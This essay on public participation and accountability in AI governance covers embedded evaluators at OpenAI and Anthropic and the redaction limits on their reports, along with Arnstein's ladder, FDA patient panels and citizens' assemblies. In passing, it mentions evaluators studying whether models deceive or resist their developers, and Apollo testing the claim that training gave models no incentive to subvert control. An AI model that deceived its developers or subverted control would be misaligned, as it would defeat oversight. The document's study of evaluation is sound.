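Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. A novice can treat this as a small part of OpenAI's track record, since comparing a promise with the published terms takes no technical knowledge.

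OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the team asks for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic admitted, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for raising the problem, but the payment could still influence Accenture's evaluation.

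### What the evaluators may publish

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
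| What the evaluator can say about this | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's complaints about access. The committee is meant to be independent of the company's managers, but giving it the findings doesn't make them public.

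An evaluator's right to describe redactions helps readers judge a report's conclusion. If readers know that half of the important evidence is missing, they can give the conclusion less weight, which they couldn't know to do if the cuts were undisclosed. But they still have to rely on the evaluator's word for what the missing evidence contained.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) shows how much evidence redaction can remove. The report examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced in October. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. That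 makes the removal more serious, because another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee, then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed, but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because these could speed up other developers. White wrote: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

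Anthropic's worry is reasonable. If the missing pages explain how to make AI research faster, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was studying. But this is a weaker reason to withhold them from elected representatives, who could read them in private. Courts and regulators in the EU can already inspect disputed trade secrets. In this case, a parliamentary committee could not check METR's conclusions or Anthropic's decision about what to remove.

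### Who sets the evaluators' questions

Neither company has announced a way for the public to tell evaluators what to examine. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and Transluce can use some of its own tests on the models it can access. Otherwise, the companies and evaluators decide together what to examine. Most of the subjects they choose concern models that deceive or resist their developers. These are important, and specialists are probably right to worry about them more than the public does. But an applicant who wonders whether a model interprets African degrees correctly has nobody to ask to check.

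Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, then report publicly. One claim in Apollo's work at OpenAI is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. This format is good because evidence can refute a specific claim, but not a general assurance that a company takes safety seriously. However, it lets the developer choose what to claim. If a company has never claimed that its model treats foreign degrees fairly, the evaluator has no such claim to test.

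The public could supply some of the claims that evaluators test. A panel of applicants might ask for evidence that a model ranks equally qualified carers and non-carers alike, and the evaluator would work out how to test it. This split would suit both, because applicants are good at judging what matters and evaluators at finding out whether a claim is true. The public could also help set risk thresholds, which Landemore and Tang object to companies writing for themselves.

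### Patients on drug panels

Drug regulation has combined technical expertise with patients' experience for decades. When a decision is difficult, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts for advice. Since the 1990s, many of these committees have included a patient representative, who has had the disease or cared for someone with it. The FDA screens representatives for conflicts of interest. They read the briefing documents, can question the company and the FDA's scientists, and on many committees can vote, though the FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's vote.

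A drug company has to run trials and hand over the data, and FDA statisticians reanalyse it, so a patient doesn't have to work out from her own experience whether the drug works. She can concentrate on whether three more months of life would be worth constant nausea, or whether the trial measured anything patients care about.

Patients had to fight for a role in planning clinical trials. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how AIDS activists in the 1980s and 1990s taught themselves the science behind the trials. They objected to rules that barred participants from taking other medicines, and some won seats on the committees that planned the research. Many had started by demanding faster approvals, but by 1994 one activist organisation, the Treatment Action Group, was asking the FDA not to rush the drug saquinavir through before a larger trial had shown what it did. Lay people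 can learn to judge technical evidence, but these activists spent years at it, and many of their lives depended on the result. A job applicant who has missed out on one job because of a ranking tool is unlikely to do the same.

The system can also fail when patients' testimony replaces trial results. In 2016, the FDA considered eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease whose main study included just 12 boys. Dozens of patients and relatives told the advisory committee that the drug worked. The committee voted against it, but the FDA approved it over the objections of its own reviewers. The families knew better than anyone how the boys were doing, but the study had no proper comparison group, so they couldn't know how the boys would have done untreated.

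Groups that represent affected people can also have financial conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy et al., 2017) found that at least 83% of 104 large US patient groups took funding from drug, medical device or biotechnology companies. If AI evaluators gave seats to groups representing applicants or benefit claimants, AI companies would have a reason to fund those groups too.

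An evaluator such as METR could easily add an applicant to its planning committee, where she could ask for a test of how models assess foreign degrees. She would still have less enforcement power behind her than a patient on a drug panel, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market if the evidence is poor. METR can only publish its findings, minus anything the company has removed.

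## When input gives people standing

Patient representatives on drug panels advise the FDA, but the FDA makes the decision. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, called this kind of arrangement placation, because people get seats and can give advice while officials keep the right to judge it. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on involving residents in Model Cities, a programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. She ranked the ways officials treated residents by how much power the residents ended up with, and placation came fifth of eight. An employer with a hiring tool could stop at any of these rungs:

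1. Manipulation: the employer puts a few friendly applicants on a committee and uses their names to promote the tool.
2. Therapy: it answers complaints about the tool by offering a course in CV writing.
3. Informing: it tells applicants that software will rank them.
4. Consultation: it surveys them.
5. Placation: it gives two of them seats on a board where managers hold the majority.
6. Partnership: it agrees the rules with an applicants' organisation, and neither side can change them alone.
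7. Delegated power: the applicants' organisation has most of the votes on how the tool ranks people.
8. Citizen control: the applicants' organisation runs the tool.

Arnstein counted the bottom two rungs as no participation and the next three as tokenism. She illustrated the therapy rung with a real case. A hospital doctor in Pennsylvania sent a seriously ill baby home with instructions to feed it sugar water, and the baby died that afternoon. The father complained to the board of a local anti-poverty agency. The board invited him to its child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital.

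Officials seldom gave up power voluntarily. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate.

### Five questions

The ladder measures who decides, which isn't enough for judging AI systems. An applicants' organisation could have full control of the hiring tool and still not know whether it picks good employees. An applicant whose degree the tool misread wants somebody to fix her record and has no interest in running the tool.

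Later work on accountability fills part of this gap. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which an organisation has to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question it and pass judgement, and may face consequences. Together with Arnstein's examples, this suggests five questions to ask about any form of public input:

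- Can people set the agenda?
- Can they get information from a source the developer doesn't control?
- Do they receive reasons when someone refuses what they asked for?
- Can they trigger a review?
- Can they obtain a remedy?

A person needs the last three to have standing, and the first two affect how much she can do with it. She doesn't need to understand machine learning for any of them, though most depend at some point on a trustworthy person who does.

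People don't need technical knowledge to help set the agenda. Surveys in American cities repeatedly found that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds most. Arnstein points out that the mothers hadn't known what else was possible, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. They needed to know about the other options, but they didn't need to understand how insurance works. Similarly, an applicant can ask for a discussion of foreign degrees without knowing how the software reads them.

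Information depends on a trustworthy expert more than anything else on the list does. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents asked why their half of a neighbourhood would get two new playgrounds and the white half four. A city official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs. Most residents didn't follow it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers saw that the city could have afforded a fairer split. A planner working for the residents could have told them this. Residents in Philadelphia had that kind of help after they negotiated more than $20,000 a month, partly to pay their own staff.

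Anyone can tell whether a stated reason answers her question. "We take fairness seriously," for example, doesn't explain why a master's degree counted as a school certificate. But she can't tell whether a more specific reason is true, so a reviewer has to check it. A plausible sign that something went wrong, like the one the father in Pennsylvania had, is enough to trigger a review. The reviewer needs technical skill, access to the system, and independence from whoever built it.

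People can check some remedies themselves, but not all. The applicant can see whether the employer has corrected its record of her degree, but it takes a test to show whether the software company has stopped the tool from misreading other people's degrees, and she has to trust whoever runs that test.

### Applying the questions

In this table, "yes" means people can insist on something, and "partly" means they get some of it or get it only on someone else's terms.

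| Mechanism | Set the agenda? | Independent information? | Reasons for refusal? | Trigger a review? | Obtain a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue's algorithm | Partly: they set the weights | No | None reported | No | No |
| Anthropic's public constitution | Partly: moderators filtered statements | No | Partly: general criteria | No | No |
| OpenAI's survey | No | No | Partly: for some proposals | No | No |
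| Microsoft's draft code | Partly: comments on the draft | No | None by early December | No | No |
| Meta's forums | No | Partly: outsiders vetted the papers | Promised | No | No |
| Habermas Machine | No | No | No | Partly: members critique the draft | No |
| Thumbs up and down | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | No | Partly: companies can redact | No | No | No |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Partly: breaches of the Act | Partly: authorities can demand documents | No | Partly: authorities must consider it | None she can demand |
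| Houston teachers' lawsuit | Partly: constitutional claims | No: the code stayed secret | Yes | Yes | Partly: after five school years |

The right-hand columns are nearly empty except for the lawsuit. A survey collects general views and has no individual decision to correct, so this isn't a flaw in the surveys, but a company can't substitute one for a complaints procedure. Only the teachers could insist on a review, and they had a union and a constitutional right to rely on.

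No mechanism gets a "yes" for independent information. This is the most serious gap, because without that information people struggle to tell whether a stated reason is true or whether a general fix has worked.

Developers could fill some of the other gaps fairly easily. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for how much power a developer or government has handed to a democratic process. At level 0, the organisation decides alone. At level 1, the public informs its decision. At level 2, the public's decision takes effect unless the organisation rejects it under criteria it set in advance. At level 3, the public's decision is binding. At level 4, certain events automatically trigger a binding process. At level 5, the public also helps decide when and how such processes run.

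Level 2 corresponds roughly to reasons, level 4 to review and level 5 to the agenda. Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's public constitution at about level 1, and say it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its rules for editing and rejecting statements beforehand. Setting those rules in advance would have taken the company very little effort.

Meta has already gone much further in content moderation. Its Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether to remove an individual post from Facebook, a power that Ovadya and colleagues rate at level 4. They rate both the board's advice on general policy and Meta's forums on AI at level 1. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forums as an expansion of the work that began with the board, but the forums' results do not bind the company.

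### The case for letting the public decide

Deliberative democrats believe that ordinary people are entitled and able to settle questions of value and risk. They think a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it, and that adding up preferences isn't enough (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). People who have heard the arguments and answered each other's objections have done that reasoning, but a product team working towards a launch date may not have.

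Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, adds that even well-meaning companies go wrong when they decide alone, because of competition, haste and blind spots. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, they can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. The hiring tool meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if many employers use it.

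Siu also says that voluntary experiments aren't enough, even though she helps run the Stanford lab that organises Meta's forums and has reason to praise them.

### The case against input without power

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warned AI researchers that participation-washing can hide relationships that take from people and give little back. The paper distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who identifies traffic lights to prove she is human is doing unpaid work for an AI company, and so are users who press thumbs up, though few of them think of it that way. Consultation is brief and happens on the organiser's terms. Participation as justice means a long relationship that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company that wants to sell one product everywhere can have such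 a relationship.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the problem to the British Empire, which ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and so made colonial orders look like local ones. They argue that citizens in a democracy have rights against the people who govern them, and that a process convened by a private company can't replace those rights. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so the criticism comes from people who have seen how a company consults.

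On this view, consulting people can leave them worse off than not consulting them. An employer with an unpopular hiring tool can survey 500 applicants, change nothing, and then defend the tool by saying that it listened to them. Without the survey, it could only assert that the tool was acceptable.

### The case for experts

Some decisions about AI could harm a great many people if they are wrong, such as judging whether a model's safeguards will stop someone using it to make a biological weapon. Whether the safeguards work is a technical question that a vote can't settle. The evidence may be too dangerous to publish, and a mistake may be impossible to reverse, so learning from errors isn't good enough. Even Ovadya and colleagues, who want more public control, warn against binding an organisation to decisions by people who were poorly informed, unrepresentative or open to manipulation.

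Leaving such choices to experts can be democratic if an elected parliament appoints the experts, sets the risk limit they must enforce and can replace them if they fail. Few governments have done this for AI, so at present the experts making these choices are mostly the developers' employees.

### The case for liability, regulation and bargaining

Others would put less effort into consulting people and more into giving them leverage. A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes will look for problems even without a consultation. Regulators can require tests, and workers can strike. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won firmer commitments than any consultation in the table produced. Under their contract, studios can't require them to use AI and must tell them when material they receive was AI-generated.

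German law gives employees something close to Arnstein's partnership. An employer with a works council, a body elected by the staff, needs the council's consent for guidelines on selecting recruits, including guidelines drawn up with AI. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. When the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays. Council members can therefore get the independent information missing from every row of the table without becoming programmers.

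But rejected applicants don't elect the works council, and current staff may not mind a tool that keeps out competitors. Applicants most need leverage over a hiring tool, yet they are among the hardest people to organise. Liability helps only people who know that a system harmed them and can prove it. Democratic Intelligence's *AI*, the programme for a conference in London in November 2026, shows growing interest in giving workers inside AI companies a voice, but this too would help employees rather than applicants.

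### Can people separate values from technical questions?

The case for experts is strongest if technical questions can be cleanly separated from questions of value, and some evidence suggests that they can. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, describes a project in which about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what would make an AI system politically biased. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, which testers could then use to measure bias as the participants had defined it. The organisation reports more than 70% consensus across the political groups.

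The organisation also worked with local groups in Sri Lanka to test chatbots on practical questions before the 2025 local elections. Most of the models gave generic, irrelevant answers. Voters were well placed to know which questions mattered and whether the answers were useful.

Arnstein's examples are less clear-cut. In Providence, a question about fairness received an answer about land costs, and residents needed help to separate the two. In Denver, professional planners decided that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents without the planners' training corrected this factual mistake by explaining that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else nearby would do. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

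Experts' assumptions affect which questions they classify as value questions, so they can't simply leave those questions to the public and decide the rest themselves. The division works better if affected people can dispute it and consult an expert of their own.

### Does advice change decisions?

Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, distinguish three effects a panel could have: decisions may match its advice, officials may consider the advice, or officials may change how they make policy. A match is the easiest to count but also the easiest to misread. For example, *Good examples of citizens' assemblies*, a page on a German site that promotes such assemblies, reports that the research ministry adopted all but one of an assembly's recommendations in its strategy on public participation. The ministry might have planned to do much of it anyway.

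Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith followed 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in Spanish towns and cities. Councils were more likely to carry out proposals that were cheap, had outside funding or had support inside the administration, and less likely to carry out those that challenged existing practice.

The most careful evidence comes from climate policy. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer 2026) examines 488 recommendations from assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and Berlin. The research team used more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys to assess what each government would have done without its assembly. About two-thirds of the recommendations went further than government policy.

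In France, about one recommendation in three had an effect, often after the government had weakened it. Two of the other assemblies had minimal impact and three had none. Governments or parliaments had ignored or rejected about six in ten of the recommendations without impact. The rest added little to existing plans, so a study that only looked for matches between recommendations and policy could have counted many of them as successes.

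France differed mainly in what its president promised beforehand. He said he would pass the proposals to parliament or a referendum "without filter", gave the members legal help with drafting, and told the government to write legislation based on their work. Journalists and campaigners could then hold him to his promise. This is good evidence that non-binding advice can change decisions, provided someone powerful has publicly committed to acting on it.

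The team found no case in which a recommendation stopped a policy plan. That is discouraging for anyone hoping an advisory panel could persuade a company not to release a product, although six assemblies on one subject can't rule out the possibility. Supporters of assemblies cite a wider range of benefits. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, which draws on 66 studies from 24 countries, says that assemblies can get around political deadlock, as Pfeffer also found in a few instances. But *The impact of deliberative mini publics*, which reviewed 121 articles on climate and energy panels, found gaps in the research on whether they improve accountability.

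Much less is known about companies. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews the purpose, design and outcomes of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Pfeffer's team questioned the people who made the decisions, but companies have less reason than governments to allow this. The Collective Intelligence Project says its evaluations influenced how AI companies tuned and released models in 2025, but it doesn't name a decision that they changed. It also says "usable leverage remains limited".

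Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one principle from the public constitution to train a model it released, so the project had at least a small effect beyond the research lab. In Meta's forum, a large majority of participants in every country wanted chatbots to avoid romance with anyone. Nearly two years later, in August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The forum had not led Meta to remove them, but the news story apparently did so within days.

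### Does consultation crowd out stronger rights?

The critics' most serious charge is that consultation takes the place of laws, unions and courts. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed two panels that advised on European technology policy. One brought 60 Belgians together for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI. The panel's experts, more than 40 in all, came largely from research, consulting and business, and none came from the trade unions or digital rights groups that were then criticising the EU's AI Act. When participants were more critical of AI than the organisers had expected, the organisers chose different experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

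At the other panel, on virtual worlds, participants watched a promotional film from the carmaker Renault, and no critic was there to respond. Only one of their final recommendations mentioned binding legislation. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panels built support for policies that the technology industry had already shaped.

Their account of how organisers steered the discussion is persuasive, though two observers can't show what the participants would have recommended if a union official had been in the room. It's also weaker evidence of displacement than it first appears, because the Belgian panel began more than two months after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act and so can't have replaced that law. There is good reason to distrust the panels' results, since the panels left out the groups that push for stronger rights, but those groups could still lobby elsewhere.

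*AI and Democratic Publics* makes a broader version of the criticism. It argues that AI companies fund research that treats democracy as deliberation among randomly chosen people and leaves out much of what a healthy democracy needs. Random selection deliberately excludes organisations, including those that can keep pressing a company after the deliberation ends.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that government action is crucial but not enough, because companies know more about their systems, act faster and operate across borders. They also think governments could adopt methods first tested in companies. This is a fair argument for doing both, but it doesn't explain what would keep a company from offering its own, weaker methods to avoid stronger government action.

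The critics may also overestimate how much legitimacy consultation gives. In survey experiments in the United States and Germany, Pfeffer and his co-authors told people that various groups had endorsed a carbon tax. An endorsement from a citizens' assembly was no more persuasive than one from the government or environmental groups, and less persuasive than one from scientists. If the same holds for AI, a company that cites a panel to win over the public may be wasting its money. It might have more success with legislators, whom the experiments didn't cover.

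Bad consultation can lead people to demand more power. Officials in New Haven, Connecticut, asked a crowded meeting to vote on a health clinic by show of hands, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. The residents demanded control, and by the time Arnstein wrote about the case, their corporation had 11 of the 21 seats on the programme's board and $110,000 of the $117,000 planning grant.

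The New Haven residents lived on the same streets and could fill a meeting hall. Rejected job applicants don't know each other, so an empty consultation is less likely to make them organise, and displacement is a bigger danger for them than it was for the residents. One sign of displacement is an employer citing its survey of applicants as an argument against a legal duty to tell them about the software. The employer is then using applicants' answers to deny them a right. An employer can survey applicants and still support that duty.
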